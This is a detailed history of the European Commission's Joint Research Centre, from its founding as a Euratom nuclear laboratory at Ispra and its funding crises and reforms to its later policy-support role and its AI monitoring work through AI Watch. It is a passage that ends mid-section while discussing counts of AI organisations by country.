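# The European Commission's Joint Research Centre: its history and the growth of its AI research

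## A nuclear laboratory on four sites, 1957–1973

The Joint Research Centre (JRC) is the European Commission's in-house science service. Its staff work at sites in five countries, doing research and supplying evidence for EU policy on subjects from food safety to artificial intelligence. It began as a laboratory for nuclear power and was called the Joint Nuclear Research Centre until 1971.

The laboratory was created by the European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom. Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany signed the Euratom Treaty in Rome on 25 March 1957, along with the treaty that created the European Economic Community (EEC). Euratom had its own five-member Commission, which proposed research programmes and carried them out if a Council of ministers from the six governments adopted them. Euratom had no income of its own, so the Council also had to approve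 a research budget every year. The laboratory's scientists worked for the Commission, but the governments funded them, and from 1962 any one government could block an important decision. The Euratom and EEC Commissions merged in 1967.

Euratom's research took two forms, direct and indirect. The Commission's own employees did direct research at the JRC, while universities, companies and national laboratories did indirect research, which Euratom paid for in whole or in part.

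Article 8 of the treaty required the Commission to establish the Joint Research Centre (JRC). According to the JRC's online history, *60 years of JRC Nuclear Safety and Security* (2023), the article also called for a uniform nuclear terminology and a standard system of nuclear measurements. The treaty came with a first five-year programme worth up to 215 million units of account (a bookkeeping currency then equal to the US dollar). *A Brief History of European Union Research Policy* (Guzzetti, 1995), published by the Commission, divides this into 66 million for the JRC's laboratories and equipment, 60 million for prototype reactors, 34.4 million for a high flux reactor (which tests materials by bombarding them with neutrons), 8 million for documentation and training, and 46.6 million for outside contracts. The total was less than a quarter of what the six states were investing in the same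 fields themselves.

### How Ispra became the main site

The treaty did not specify where the laboratory would be. *Nuclear Settlers in a European Land* (Gerlini, 2024) reconstructs the choice from the Euratom Commission's papers. Jules Guéron, a French physical chemist who directed Euratom's research, set out the options in April 1958 and came to favour taking over an existing laboratory, which would save time and trained staff, who were scarce. He also thought a transfer was politically safer than a new building, because a government that handed over a working laboratory committed itself more deeply than one that promised to help build a new one. In return, the country would gain prestige and a larger centre than it could pay for alone. Guéron's one condition was that the country should not build a new national laboratory for at least five years without Euratom's approval.

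Others in the Commission liked the idea of a network of smaller centres, but Guéron feared this would leave Euratom without a significant laboratory.

The obvious French candidate, Saclay near Paris, was too big for the budget and too close to France's nuclear weapons programme. Guéron preferred Grenoble and negotiated for it separately with the French. Charles de Gaulle, who disliked supranational bodies, returned to power in June 1958. Early the next year Francis Perrin, the High Commissioner of the French atomic energy agency, broke off the talks. Guéron and Etienne Hirsch, the new president of the Euratom Commission, turned to Karlsruhe. The German authorities refused to give it up but agreed to host a specialised Euratom laboratory there.

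That left Ispra, a small town near Lake Maggiore in northern Italy, where the Italian nuclear research committee was still building its first centre around a small research reactor bought from the United States. Enrico Medi, the Italian member of the Euratom Commission, had proposed the site months before. In Guéron's view, Euratom took Ispra "for want of anything better", a remark Gerlini takes from a history by Friedrich Geiss.

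Hirsch signed the agreement with the Italian government in Rome on 22 July 1959. Most Italian newspaper articles opposed it. Ispra was the country's only nuclear centre and received 40% of the national nuclear budget, and critics complained that Italy was losing an investment of many billions of lire. Opponents in parliament accused the government of giving the other five countries a present. Felice Ippolito, the secretary general of the Italian committee, replied that a joint centre would also be Italian, since Italy was one of its six owners. Supporters in the press expected the Community to pay for a much larger laboratory than Italy could afford.

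Ratification was slow, and the formal transfer took place only on 1 March 1961. The first Euratom staff had arrived in July 1960 to find offices without chairs, because departing Italian researchers had taken the furniture. The Italian government had promised 400 flats by May 1961 and 1,500 by the end of that year, but failed to deliver them. Ispra still had 960 employees at the end of 1961, 160 more than planned.

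Three smaller establishments joined Ispra, each with its own host government, so Guéron did not get a single strong centre. Karlsruhe studied the transuranium elements, which are heavier than uranium, and mainly plutonium as a reactor fuel. Geel, in Belgium, housed the Central Bureau for Nuclear Measurements, which used particle accelerators to measure physical constants very precisely. Petten, on land that the Dutch national centre had ceded, was a general-purpose laboratory like Ispra. It tested materials in the High Flux Reactor and worked on high-temperature gas-cooled reactors.

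Published dates for these sites conflict, partly because they refer to different events.

| Site | Agreement with the host state | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Ispra | Signed 22 July 1959 | Transfer to Euratom, 1 March 1961 |
| Karlsruhe | Signed 1960; in force 30 October 1962 (Joint Research Centre) or December 1960 (Guzzetti) | Ground broken 1963; in operation 1965 |
| Geel | Signed June 1961 (Guzzetti) | Founded 1960 (Joint Research Centre) |
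| Petten | Signed July 1961 (Guzzetti) | High Flux Reactor first ran in 1961 |

For Karlsruhe, the later date is more likely to be the entry into force, since building began only in 1963, and December 1960 may well be the date of signature. Geel's founding date isn't tied to a particular event, so the June 1961 signature is a more reliable date to use.

### CETIS and machine translation

Ispra also had a computing centre, the European Scientific Data Processing Centre (CETIS). The centre spent most of its effort on reactor work, but it also served the Commission and other Community institutions and did research on mathematics, documentation systems and machine translation.

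The translation work was needed because roughly a quarter of the world's scientific publications were in Russian. Sergei Perschke, the linguist who ran the service from 1965, gave this estimate in *Machine Translation* (1970). Euratom obtained its first system, a Russian–English program built by Georgetown University in Washington, through a research contract in 1963. Perschke's *The Use of Machine Translation in Documentation* (1969) gives the fullest description of its use at Ispra.

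A typist first keyed the Russian text onto punched cards or paper tape. The program looked up each word in a dictionary of about 30,000 entries, replaced it with an English one and applied a few rules for the differences between the two grammars. It ran on software called the Simulated Linguistic Computer. Perschke (1968) explained in *The Use of the "SLC" System in Automatic Indexing* that this software made an ordinary computer imitate a hypothetical one whose basic instructions were suited to handling language. The program did not analyse the full structure of a sentence, and it mostly ignored the problem of words with several meanings.

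In the program's translation, an article on strain gauges describes a technical problem "which did not obtain up to the right time of satisfactory solution", meaning nobody had solved it yet. The program also looked up formulae and foreign words as if they were Russian, so Cu, the symbol for copper, could come out as "Chew". Readers received the translations unedited, with a copy of the Russian original so that they could find the equations.

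The system translated about 60,000 words an hour and cost some seven dollars per 1,000 words, which Perschke considered highly competitive with human translators. Demand was small but grew from about 30 texts in 1965 to 60 in 1966 and 120 in 1967, when the texts totalled some 700,000 words. Part of the growth came from a bulletin, *New Titles*, in which CETIS printed machine-translated tables of contents from Soviet journals. The share of translations that came more than a year after the original publication fell from 70% in 1966 to 40% in 1967. CETIS also tried using the system to assign English keywords to about 70 Russian abstracts, so that a translated abstract would arrive already indexed.

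CETIS had not systematically evaluated its machine translations by 1968. Perschke pointed out that no customer had ever asked for a human translation of the same text, but this is weak evidence of quality, since a reader who gave up on a page would not have asked either. A later trial with the European Translations Centre in Delft offered free translations to outside users, and Perschke reported that 90% of the responses so far were positive. The complaints were about missing technical terms, clumsy English and slow reading. An American government committee had been much harsher about the whole field in 1966, finding machine translation slower and less accurate than human translation, and twice as expensive. The historian Hutchins (2014) considers the output of that generation of systems, including Ispra's, disappointing but says it still met many readers' need for quick information.

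CETIS wanted to replace the Georgetown program with its own, which would have 180,000 dictionary entries and run five times as fast. *Methodology and Software Development for Application in Information Science* (Perschke and Fangmeyer, 1972) reports that by 1970 CETIS was ready to start building three systems in earnest: general software for processing language, an automatic system for storing and retrieving documents, and the new Russian–English translator. In the longer term, it hoped to build a program that could translate between any two of the Community's four official languages, work then done by about 500 graduate translators.

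It is uncertain when the Georgetown system stopped. Pigott (1993) wrote that it was used until the late 1960s, but this is too early, since Perschke described a running service in 1970. Hutchins (1981), in *The Evolution of Machine Translation Systems*, wrote that it had been in regular operation "until very recently", which would mean well over a decade of use. The Commission meanwhile began developing another system, Systran, in February 1976. Its first language pair was English–French, according to Pigott (1983) in *Systran Machine Translation at the EC Commission*.

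### Orgel and the fight over money

The laboratory's fate depended on reactors rather than computing. Ispra's main project was Orgel, short for the French words for "organic" and "heavy water". The design burned natural uranium, used heavy water to slow the neutrons and carried the heat away with an organic liquid. Euratom chose it because no member state was developing such a reactor alone, and hoped it would lead to a European line of power stations. The plan was to build a low-power experiment to check the physics, then a test reactor called Essor, and then a prototype by the end of the 1960s. The second five-year programme, for 1963–1967, set aside 57 million of its 425 million units of account for Orgel, on top of 75 million for Ispra itself.

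By then the governments' nuclear policies were diverging. Oil was cheap, which made nuclear power much less urgent, and France and Germany were building their own nuclear industries. Communauté européenne's *Resolving the Euratom crisis* (1968), a summary of a Commission white paper in the Community's information bulletin, put Euratom's share at less than 12% of the six countries' spending on nuclear research. Ten years of Euratom research had cost about as much as the national programmes cost in 1967 alone.

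If French and German companies were the ones able to exploit the results, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands wanted their contributions back as contracts or laboratories on their own territory. This demand was known as *juste retour*, or fair return. France replied that contracts should go to the most capable centres and that the smaller countries could fairly expect knowledge in return. It also blamed *juste retour* for scattering the JRC over several countries. The argument has some merit, though Gerlini's account shows that France's own refusal of Grenoble had contributed to the scattering.

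The quarrel became public in May 1965, when the Commission asked for another 50 million units of account to cover rising prices. The Council gave 5.5 million. It also imposed month-by-month approval of spending, which ruled out any new project. Ispra did comparatively well from the compromise, because the Council moved 34.8 million from other work to a few priorities there, including Orgel.

Despite the extra money, Orgel found no buyer. Euratom presented the design to the nuclear industry at a symposium in Ispra in October 1965, but companies had made their basic investments years earlier, and American light-water reactors were already on the market. The United States was interested in the cooling method, but France blocked a cooperation agreement. When the Commission invited bids for the industrial design of a prototype in 1967, only the consortium that had built Essor responded. Guzzetti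 judges that the reactor was probably technically sound, but nobody could show that it would be cheaper. The Council abandoned Orgel in June 1969, leaving Essor, which had started up in 1967, without the project it was meant to serve.

The second five-year programme expired at the end of 1967, and the Council could not agree on a third. In November 1968 the French research minister, Robert Galley, proposed a shorter list of tasks that would need only 35–40% of the research centres' staff. On the night of 20 December the ministers settled on a stopgap for 1969. *The European nuclear research crisis* (Gérard, 1969), written a few weeks later, reports that it provided 120 million francs for a joint programme and the same amount for supplementary programmes that France would not join. The ministers gave themselves until July 1969 to adopt a multi-year plan, but did not adopt one until February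 1973. In the meantime, Karlsruhe and Geel could carry on with routine specialised work, but Ispra and Petten had no real projects.

### Spinelli's reform

Altiero Spinelli, an Italian federalist who wanted a much stronger Community, became the commissioner responsible for the JRC in 1970. He brought in outside advisers, who recommended fundamental research instead of large industrial projects. Late that year he proposed new staff contracts that would let managers move researchers between jobs, or dismiss them, according to ability rather than formal rank. The staff at Ispra went on strike from 26 November to 7 December. Spinelli went there a few days later, accepted that the plan was deeply unpopular and told the assembled workforce that the centre had already been dying and that he would simply have left it alone if he had wanted it dead.

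In January 1971 the Commission gave the JRC's management more power over its research programmes and moved the headquarters of the responsible directorate-general (a Commission department) to Ispra, where it stayed until 1974. It also dropped the word "Nuclear" from the laboratory's name. The new name reflected the Commission's intentions more than the laboratory's work, because the Council had not yet agreed to any large non-nuclear programme.

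The Commission put its three-year plan to the Council on 6 December 1971. The plan would have closed Essor, restricted the supplementary programmes and hired 100 people. Four delegations backed it, and Italy fought for Essor. France proposed a different common programme, which would have kept Karlsruhe at full strength, Geel at 80% and Ispra at 12%, and closed Petten. Countries that wanted more could pay for it themselves. Guzzetti prints Spinelli's own account of the meeting, which is hardly neutral but explains why the French plan failed. Upkeep and other fixed costs made up nearly 80% of the JRC's budget, and only the Council could dismiss the staff. Late in the evening, the French representative realised that France would pay more with no programme than with almost any programme. Two weeks later, the Council renewed the old programme for another year and added a few non-nuclear projects.

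Spinelli tried again in June 1972. *Objectives and instruments of a common policy for scientific research* (1972), a paper that the Commission of the European Communities sent to the Council, argued in its preface that the JRC made sense only as part of a research policy covering much more than nuclear power. It called a smaller staff a "painful but necessary prelude to convalescence". The heads of government met in Paris that autumn and agreed in principle that the JRC could do non-nuclear research.

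On 5 February 1973 the Council at last agreed a programme for 1973–1976. The JRC gave up developing reactors for industry and took on long-term research into the safety of nuclear fission. It was also to do more public service work for the Community, on the model of the measurement bureau at Geel. Non-nuclear research received a legal basis in Article 235 of the EEC Treaty, a catch-all clause that allowed the Council to act by unanimous vote where the treaty gave no specific power. Italy took responsibility for Essor. The supplementary programmes continued on a much smaller scale, and all four sites survived. The JRC had 1,582 scientific and technical staff in 1974, compared with the 2,530 planned for the end of 1967.

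Some governments had wanted to close the centre, while others mainly wanted to protect the laboratory on their own soil. The treaty contained no procedure for closing the centre. Spinelli would have accepted closure, but since the Council could not close the JRC, he thought an imperfect reform was better than carrying on as before.

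## From nuclear laboratory to science service, 1973–2010

After the 1973 compromise, the JRC concentrated on nuclear safety and began work on the environment, materials and remote sensing (observing the earth from satellites and aircraft). Disputes over funding eased, and Guzzetti records that the Council approved the next two programmes without great difficulty, at 346 million units of account for 1977–1980 and 510 million for 1980–1983.

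Ispra still hoped for a large project of its own. A committee looking for a site for the Joint European Torus, a fusion experiment, rated Ispra the best candidate, but the leading member states and many fusion scientists opposed it, and Ispra got only a supporting role. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station in the United States, the JRC devoted almost half of its 1980–1983 funds to nuclear safety. Italy proposed using Essor, the test reactor built for Orgel, for Super-SARA, an experiment to show what happens to nuclear fuel when a reactor loses its coolant. The Council agreed in May 1981, when the project was expected to cost about 110 million units of account up to 1986. Less than two years later, the estimate was almost 300 million ECU (the European Currency Unit, which had replaced the unit of account and later became the euro). The Council cancelled the project,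 which left Essor without a purpose for the second time.

By then the Commission had put the JRC's management under Directorate-General XII, its research department. The 1984–1987 programme provided 700 million ECU and an early-retirement scheme meant to make room for younger researchers with other specialities. This did not satisfy the critics. The Single European Act, a treaty reform signed in 1986, gave the Community a formal role in research and tied that role to industrial competitiveness, a goal the JRC was badly prepared to serve.

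Ispra received three quarters of the budget, but national programmes had often overtaken it in solar energy, nuclear safety and reactor design, according to The Scientist's *Joint Centers to Seek Outside Funds*. In 1987 Lord Plumb, the president of the European Parliament, promised a "root and branch reform" to make the centre more cost-effective and "market-oriented".

The Commission had already asked a group of industrialists, chaired by Shell's research director, Harry Beckers, for advice in 1986. The group concluded that the JRC's main problems came from its vague relationship as supplier to the Commission, its customer, which left it with little responsibility for what it produced. It recommended that the customer define and pay for the research it needs, and that the JRC find more customers, including companies, national agencies and Commission departments other than DG XII.

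### The 1988 reorganisation

Karl-Heinz Narjes, the commissioner responsible for research, largely accepted this advice. In October 1987 the Commission published *A New Outlook for the Joint Research Centre*, a ten-year plan. The JRC would remain part of the Commission, but its own research programmes would provide no more than 60% of its funding by 1991 and 50% by 2000. The rest would come from work for Commission departments and outside customers. Scientific units would manage their own money and staff. Temporary contracts would become temporary in practice. Until then, the JRC had continued programmes indefinitely and renewed the researchers' contracts along with them.

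The Council approved the guidelines in June 1988. In place of a structure that divided staff between projects and disciplines, the JRC now had nine institutes. Geel and Karlsruhe kept one each, and Petten shared an institute for advanced materials with Ispra. The other six were at Ispra and covered the environment, remote sensing, safety technology, information technology and electronics, systems engineering and informatics, and prospective technological studies. CORDIS's *Specific research programmes (EEC) to be implemented by the Joint Research Centre*, from the Commission's research information service, gives the new mission in four parts:

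- research under the Community's multi-year framework programme;
- scientific and technical support for Commission departments;
- paid services for outside bodies;
- exploratory research to prepare new activities.

The Council's figures for 1988–1991 did not match the Commission's ambitions. The Council gave the JRC 700 million ECU for its own programmes, including 448.3 million for Euratom research, and allowed for 120 million of work for Commission departments and 130 million for outside customers. The JRC's own programmes would therefore still make up 74% of the total. In its annual report for 1994, the Joint Research Centre (1995) counted only 43.85 million ECU in orders from outside customers in 1988–1991, about a third of what the Council had allowed for. In 1992 the JRC's own programmes still took 65% of the budget.

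It also remained unclear who the customer was. The Council wanted the customer principle to apply to everything the JRC did, but accepted that the final customer for much of the work was the Community as a whole, which could not commission a study or withhold payment if the work was poor.

The Institute for Systems Engineering and Informatics at Ispra later absorbed the institute for information technology and electronics, which reduced the number of institutes to eight. According to CORDIS's *Institute for Systems Engineering and Informatics*, its mission was to be a "central and independent centre of excellence" in complex systems engineering, with a focus on safety and standards. Its work included testing solar panels to prepare common standards and using lasers to look for damage in structures. In 1994 it also had a small exploratory project on neural networks, programs that learn from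 examples.

The JRC also took part in Formentor, an industrial project to build an expert system, a program that applies specialists' knowledge to a problem. The system advised operators of complex plants in real time when something went wrong. The partners tested it with British Petroleum and then installed a full-scale version on a unit of a Total refinery.

### A foresight institute in Seville

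The Institute for Prospective Technological Studies (IPTS) existed at Ispra from 1988, but it became fully active only after it moved to Seville in 1994. The idea for it went back to 1974, when the Council commissioned a study called *Europe Plus Thirty*. About fifty researchers considered whether the Community needed long-term forecasts and its own office for technology assessment, which means working out the unintended effects of a technology in advance. The US Congress had set up such an office in 1972. The researchers recommended a single forecasting group of about fifteen people, attached to the Commission, to do both jobs across all areas of policy. The group would describe possible futures and leave the choice between them to politicians.

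In 1978 the Council approved a much smaller project, a five-year trial called FAST with ten staff and 4.4 million ECU, limited to science and technology. An assessment of its second phase, which ran from 1983 to 1987, found that nobody had settled who its client was. FAST had built broad models that any department could use, but most departments wanted narrower studies of their own subjects and preferred to do their own strategic thinking. A permanent institute would face the same problem.

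Antonio Ruberti, the research commissioner, and Elías Fereres, Spain's secretary of state for universities and research, signed the agreement for the Seville institute on 15 April 1994. It opened on 1 September in the Cartuja technology park. CORDIS's announcement, *The Joint Research Centre's Institute for Prospective Technological Studies established in Seville*, shows what both sides could gain but doesn't explain why the Commission preferred Seville to other cities. The institute signed a cooperation agreement with the University of Seville on the same day, and Spain's national research council was due to open a centre nearby, so the institute would strengthen Cartuja as a regional research centre. The JRC gained its first site outside the original six member states, and its Board of Governors hoped for closer collaboration around the Mediterranean.

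IPTS was to give EU and other European authorities objective data on broad trends in science and technology. It would set up a European Science and Technology Observatory to collect information on research policy in the industrialised countries, and a monitoring system to spot breakthroughs early and alert policymakers. Édith Cresson, Ruberti's successor, inaugurated this "technology watch" in December 1995. Desk research on technology was new for the JRC, whose other institutes depended on laboratories, reactors or satellite data.

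### The growth of policy support

In 1994 the JRC spent 66% of its budget on its own research programmes and 23% on support for Commission departments. The Board had planned since 1990 for the support share to grow. Environmental policy took 27.8% of the support budget, energy 27.3% and agriculture 14.2%.

Much of this was technical work that a ministry could not easily do itself. For the environment department, the JRC ran a reference laboratory for air pollution, collected data on the risks of chemicals and opened a centre to validate alternatives to animal tests. It also helped assemble an atlas of contamination from the Chernobyl accident. For agriculture, it used satellite images to estimate crop areas and harvests, and nuclear magnetic resonance to find out where the alcohol in wines and spirits came from. Karlsruhe used its older nuclear skills to analyse smuggled nuclear material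 that the German authorities had seized, with a mass spectrometer that could detect impurities of 100 parts per trillion.

About 75% of the JRC's contracts with paying outsiders were in the nuclear sector, and industry placed 57% of the orders. The search for customers therefore did little to move the JRC away from its original field, while the policy departments did much more.

From 1995 the Council also made the JRC compete with universities and companies for some EU research money. The Board pressed for more freedom in staffing and budgets so that the JRC could compete properly. As a first step, the Commission made the JRC a separate directorate-general again in early 1996 (Joint Research Centre, 1996).

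In 1999 policy support became the JRC's official purpose. The annual report for that year, in EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2000)366* (2000), defines the mission as "customer-driven scientific and technical support" for making, carrying out and monitoring EU policies. The JRC presented each planned project to the departments that would use the results and revised the plans after their comments. The Commission then adopted a programme of 101 projects. Nuclear research was down to 27% of the JRC's activities. Geel, once the nuclear measurement bureau, produced the world's first reference materials for detecting genetically modified organisms, which laboratories use to check that their tests work. Petten's reactor made the isotopes for more than 60% of Europe's ten million isotope-based medical diagnoses each year.

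### How the science service works

The method that the JRC introduced in 1999 is still recognisable. A study usually begins with a policy department that is preparing a law or has to enforce one. Before planning its work, the JRC meets these departments in groups to find out what they will need. *Interim evaluation of the activities of the Joint Research Centre* (Heuer, Florea and colleagues, 2023) found that these meetings had brought the work closer to policy needs. The JRC also takes urgent requests, as it did during the COVID-19 pandemic, and keeps some time for exploratory research that no department has ordered.

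The JRC groups its work into portfolios that bring together scientists from several sites and disciplines. The 2023–2024 work programme had 33 portfolios, and the 2025–2027 programme, which the Commission adopted in May 2025, has 25, according to the Czech Academy of Sciences' *The European Commission adopts JRC Work Programme 2025-2027* (2025). One of the 25 is "AI and data".

The Board of Governors gives its opinion before that decision. Each member state proposes a senior representative, whom the Commission then nominates, and associated countries such as Israel and Turkey send participants. GSRI's *JRC Board of Governors* (2025), a presentation from Greece's research secretariat, describes the representatives as ministry officials close to the minister or experienced science managers. They serve renewable three-year terms and meet three times a year, once online. The Board advises on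 strategy, science and finances, and its members also represent the JRC's interests in their home countries, according to the Joint Research Centre's *Organisation*. The Board can't veto the work programme. A draft of the next EU research programme, on EU Monitor, requires only that the work programme "take into account" the Board's opinion.

Three EU programmes provide most of the JRC's money: Horizon Europe (the general research programme), Euratom's research and training programme, and a fund for decommissioning old nuclear installations. The Joint Research Centre's *We do Science for Policy*, a leaflet on the 2025–2027 programme, puts the annual budget at around €600 million, including about €100 million earned from Commission departments and outside customers. Heuer and colleagues gave a figure of around €400 million, which probably leaves out decommissioning and earned income. They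 also noted a 20% cut in the Euratom part. The JRC had about 2,700 employees in 2024, 70% of them in research (Joint Research Centre, 2024). In 1994 it had 1,845 officials and temporary staff, plus 354 visiting scientists and fellows.

These people work at six locations, whose present roles the Joint Research Centre's *6 sites across 5 EU countries* sets out.

| Site | Current role |
|---|---|
| Brussels, Belgium | Headquarters and scientific, technical and financial management |
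| Geel, Belgium | Reference materials and measurement methods |
| Ispra, Italy | Large research campus with many laboratories |
| Karlsruhe, Germany | Nuclear safety and security |
| Petten, Netherlands | Sustainable energy, nuclear safety, mobility and climate |
| Seville, Spain | Research to inform and shape EU policies |

When a study is finished, the policy department decides how to use it. If the study concerns a new law, the department drafts a proposal, the commissioners adopt it, and in most cases the Parliament and the Council amend it and vote on it. The JRC has no vote at any stage. Its influence depends on whether the department requested the study early enough and whether the drafters find the evidence useful.

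### Independence from the Commission

The Commission employs the JRC's scientists, adopts their work programme and is their main customer, so a department that has already chosen a policy may want the JRC to support it rather than test it. The JRC nevertheless describes its work as independent. Ballario, Calza and colleagues (2026) call it the Commission's "in-house research centre" and a provider of "independent, evidence-based science".

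The annual report for 1999 was more specific, claiming that the JRC was independent of "special interests, private or national". This is reasonable, since the JRC doesn't belong to any one government and companies provide only a small part of its income. But it doesn't address concerns about the Commission's own influence.

The funding offers some protection because EU research programmes pay the staff directly, so a policy department can't stop a scientist's salary over an unwelcome result. The industrialists of 1986 wanted customers to define and pay for the research, which would have made the JRC more responsive but easier to put under pressure. The work that departments now pay for separately carries some of that risk.

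The Joint Research Centre's *Scientific excellence for EU policy* reports that one in four JRC publications from 2020–2024 was among the world's most-cited 10%, and that more than eight in ten had co-authors from other organisations. Outside co-authors make it harder to distort a result unnoticed. Citations are good evidence of quality, but they reveal little about which questions a department chose not to ask. The JRC also counts more than 5,400 citations of its work in EU policy documents over the same years. These show that the Commission and other EU bodies use its research, but they might cite convenient findings just as readily as awkward ones.

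Outside evaluations have been favourable on the whole. Heuer and colleagues, nine experts from universities and research bodies led by a former head of the particle physics laboratory CERN, judged the JRC's work relevant and of high quality and counted its independence among its strengths. But they were asked to assess relevance, efficiency, effectiveness, coherence and added value for the EU, not independence. They reviewed 60 case studies of the JRC's impact and interviewed three Board members and eight people from other Commission departments and the Committee of the Regions, an EU advisory body. Most of the interviewees had a reason to value the JRC. An earlier panel, which evaluated the JRC's work from 2007 to 2013, could rarely examine individual research projects, as the Joint Research Centre (2016) acknowledges.

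The 2023 panel found that the JRC's list of urgent topics kept growing and that it was "unclear who sets priorities". It also asked the JRC to be more open about gaps and uncertainties in its evidence. Pressure from the Commission is probably more likely to affect which studies the JRC does, and when, than what its scientists write in them. Testing this would require comparing the departments' requests and the JRC's drafts with the published reports, which neither panel did.

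## Digital and AI research in Seville and Ispra, 2010–2020

AI was a minor subject at the JRC until 2018, but two sites were already doing related work. In Seville, IPTS studied how digital technology spreads through companies, schools and workplaces. In Ispra, engineers wrote software to analyse news reports and tested the security of digital systems.

IPTS's best-known product from these years is DigComp, a 2013 framework that divides digital competence into 21 skills, such as judging online information and protecting personal data. Its PREDICT project, which tracked research spending in the digital industries, mattered more for AI. New industries are slow to appear in official statistics, so the PREDICT researchers began searching patents, scientific papers and business records for organisations working on a new technology. They called this the techno-economic segments method, and the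 JRC later used it to count the world's AI organisations.

### News, translation and fingerprints in Ispra

Researchers at Ispra built the Europe Media Monitor in the early 2000s to automate part of the Commission's press monitoring. The software visits news sites throughout the day, sorts articles by subject using lists of weighted words, and groups those with similar vocabulary, since they probably describe the same event. If a subject suddenly gets more coverage than usual, the software sends an alert. By 2009 its public versions each covered between 19 and 50 languages. One of them, MedISys, looks for early reports of disease outbreaks.

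The same group released large multilingual text collections. EU law exists in every official language, so its paragraphs can serve as examples of translation. JRC-Acquis, published in 2006, matched these paragraphs across more than 20 languages. In 2009 Philipp Koehn and Alexandra Birch of the University of Edinburgh and Ralf Steinberger of the JRC used the collection to train 462 translation systems, one for each direction between every pair of 22 languages. In 1970 CETIS, Ispra's old computing centre, had hoped to translate between four languages. Neural networks have since replaced the statistical methods used in 2009, but they also learn from parallel texts.

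Ispra's security research had a clearer effect on EU law. In 2009 the EU provisionally exempted children under 12 from giving fingerprints for passports, and called for an independent authority to conduct a large study of whether younger children's prints were reliable. The JRC published the results in 2013 as *Fingerprint Recognition for Children*. Because fingers grow, software might fail to match a child's print with one taken years earlier. The researchers tested this on prints from Portuguese passport applications, including pairs from the same child several years apart. Growth had a limited effect, and image quality mattered more. They concluded that software could recognise children aged 6 to 12 with satisfactory accuracy.

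The Commission cited the study in 2016 when it proposed lowering the minimum age in Eurodac, the EU's fingerprint database for asylum seekers, from 14 to 6. The Parliament and the Council agreed in 2024, having already lowered the age for visa applicants from 12 to 6 in 2021. The JRC had shown that the technology could work, but its tests could not settle whether fingerprinting six-year-olds respects children's rights. A larger Ispra study in 2018 extended the work to infants and the elderly, and found that their fingerprints were of lower quality than those of other age groups.

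### The 2016 reorganisation

In July 2016 the JRC replaced its seven institutes with directorates organised by theme. Most of the institutes had been based at a single site, whereas a directorate could combine staff from several. The JRC dropped the name IPTS and moved much of that institute's work to a new Growth and Innovation Directorate. Three units did most of the work described here.

| Unit | Directorate | Site | Work related to AI |
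|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Economy | Growth and Innovation | Seville and Ispra | AI Watch, HUMAINT, economics of data |
| Cyber and Digital Citizens' Security | Space, Security and Migration | Ispra | Cybersecurity, biometrics, robustness of AI |
| Text and Data Mining | Competences | Ispra | Europe Media Monitor, language tools |

The Digital Economy Unit worked in both Seville and Ispra. The contact address for its work on defining AI was in Seville, but two of its senior researchers, Massimo Craglia and Stefano Nativi, worked in Ispra.

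### Why AI became a priority in 2018

European governments were afraid of falling behind. In 2016, venture capitalists invested €6.5 billion in the EU and €39.4 billion in the United States, according to Stix (2021), and China had announced that it would lead the world in AI by 2030. The EU's heads of government asked the Commission for a common approach. On 10 April 2018, 24 member states and Norway signed a declaration of cooperation on AI, and the other member states joined later. On 25 April, the Commission published a strategy to strengthen European AI research and industry, prepare for changes in work and society, and set up an ethical and legal framework. The Commission also promised €1.5 billion for AI research in 2018–2020, a 70% increase.

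Four weeks later the JRC held its first internal workshop on AI, in Ispra, with the other sites connected online. The organisers wanted to find out which of the JRC's scientists were already using AI and how they could meet the Commission's growing demand for advice. A second workshop followed in July 2019, and Nativi (2020) edited its proceedings, *Artificial Intelligence at the JRC*.

The JRC's main contribution in 2018 was the book-length report *Artificial Intelligence*, which it launched on 4 December. In it, Craglia, Annoni and colleagues (2018) covered law, ethics, education, economics, cybersecurity, energy use and data. They defined AI as any machine or algorithm that can observe its environment, learn, and use what it has learned to take intelligent action or propose decisions. They warned that many machine-learning systems reached their outputs in ways that even specialists could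 not fully explain. They found neither theory nor evidence conclusive about AI's effect on jobs. They recommended building on several hundred existing Digital Innovation Hubs, which help small companies adopt new technology, so that each region could pool its data and develop AI for its own needs.

At the launch of its report, the Joint Research Centre (2018) presented "AI for society" as a European alternative to "AI for profit" and "AI for control". This was close to what the Commission had already decided. The report came more than seven months after the Commission's strategy, so it could support but not shape it. It appeared just before the Coordinated Plan on AI, though, which the Commission and the member states published the same month.

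The report repeated a 2016 US government forecast that AI with general abilities was several decades away, but many researchers now expect it much sooner.

### How AI Watch defined and counted AI

The Coordinated Plan gave the JRC the continuing job of monitoring AI in Europe through a new observatory, AI Watch. The idea came from DG CONNECT, the Commission's digital policy department (Desruelle, Delipetrev and colleagues, 2020, *AI Watch 2019 Activity Report*). The Digital Economy Unit ran AI Watch, and a steering group of national representatives gave guidance and checked information about their own countries. The observatory tracked national strategies, investment, robotics, the use of AI in public services and technical progress in AI.

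The team had to define AI before it could count anything. In *AI Watch. Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Samoili, López Cobo and colleagues (2020) collected definitions from 55 documents published since 1955, of which 29 came from governments and international bodies, 23 from researchers and three from market analysts. Most definitions were too vague to use for measurement, and many compared machines with human intelligence, which is hard to define. But four features kept appearing: perceiving the environment, processing information, making decisions and achieving set goals.

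The team started from a definition by the Commission's expert group on AI that covered all four. It then made the definition usable in three steps:

1. It divided AI into five core domains (reasoning, planning, learning, communication and perception) and three broader ones (systems that combine several abilities, such as robots and automated vehicles; AI services; and ethics and philosophy).
2. It collected the most frequent keywords from AI journals and from companies' descriptions of themselves, and had experts choose among them. A program that finds groups of words occurring together then suggested further terms without the experts' help.
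3. Outside specialists reviewed the merged list for synonyms and gaps.

The JRC then searched for these keywords in patents, conference papers, research projects and company records. Any company, university, research institute or public body that turned up counted as an AI "player". For 2009–2018, AI Watch found close to 58,000 relevant documents and 34,000 players.

The 2018 report had used an early version of the same method and found about 35,000 players. The United States had 28% of them, the EU 25% and China 23%. The EU had slightly more players per billion euros of GDP, at 0.59, compared with 0.57 in the United States and 0.43 in China. The mix of players differed more. The United States had 41% of the world's purely industrial players and 13% of those doing research, while China had 7% of the purely industrial players and 42% of those doing research. China also had 57% of the organisations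 applying for AI patents.

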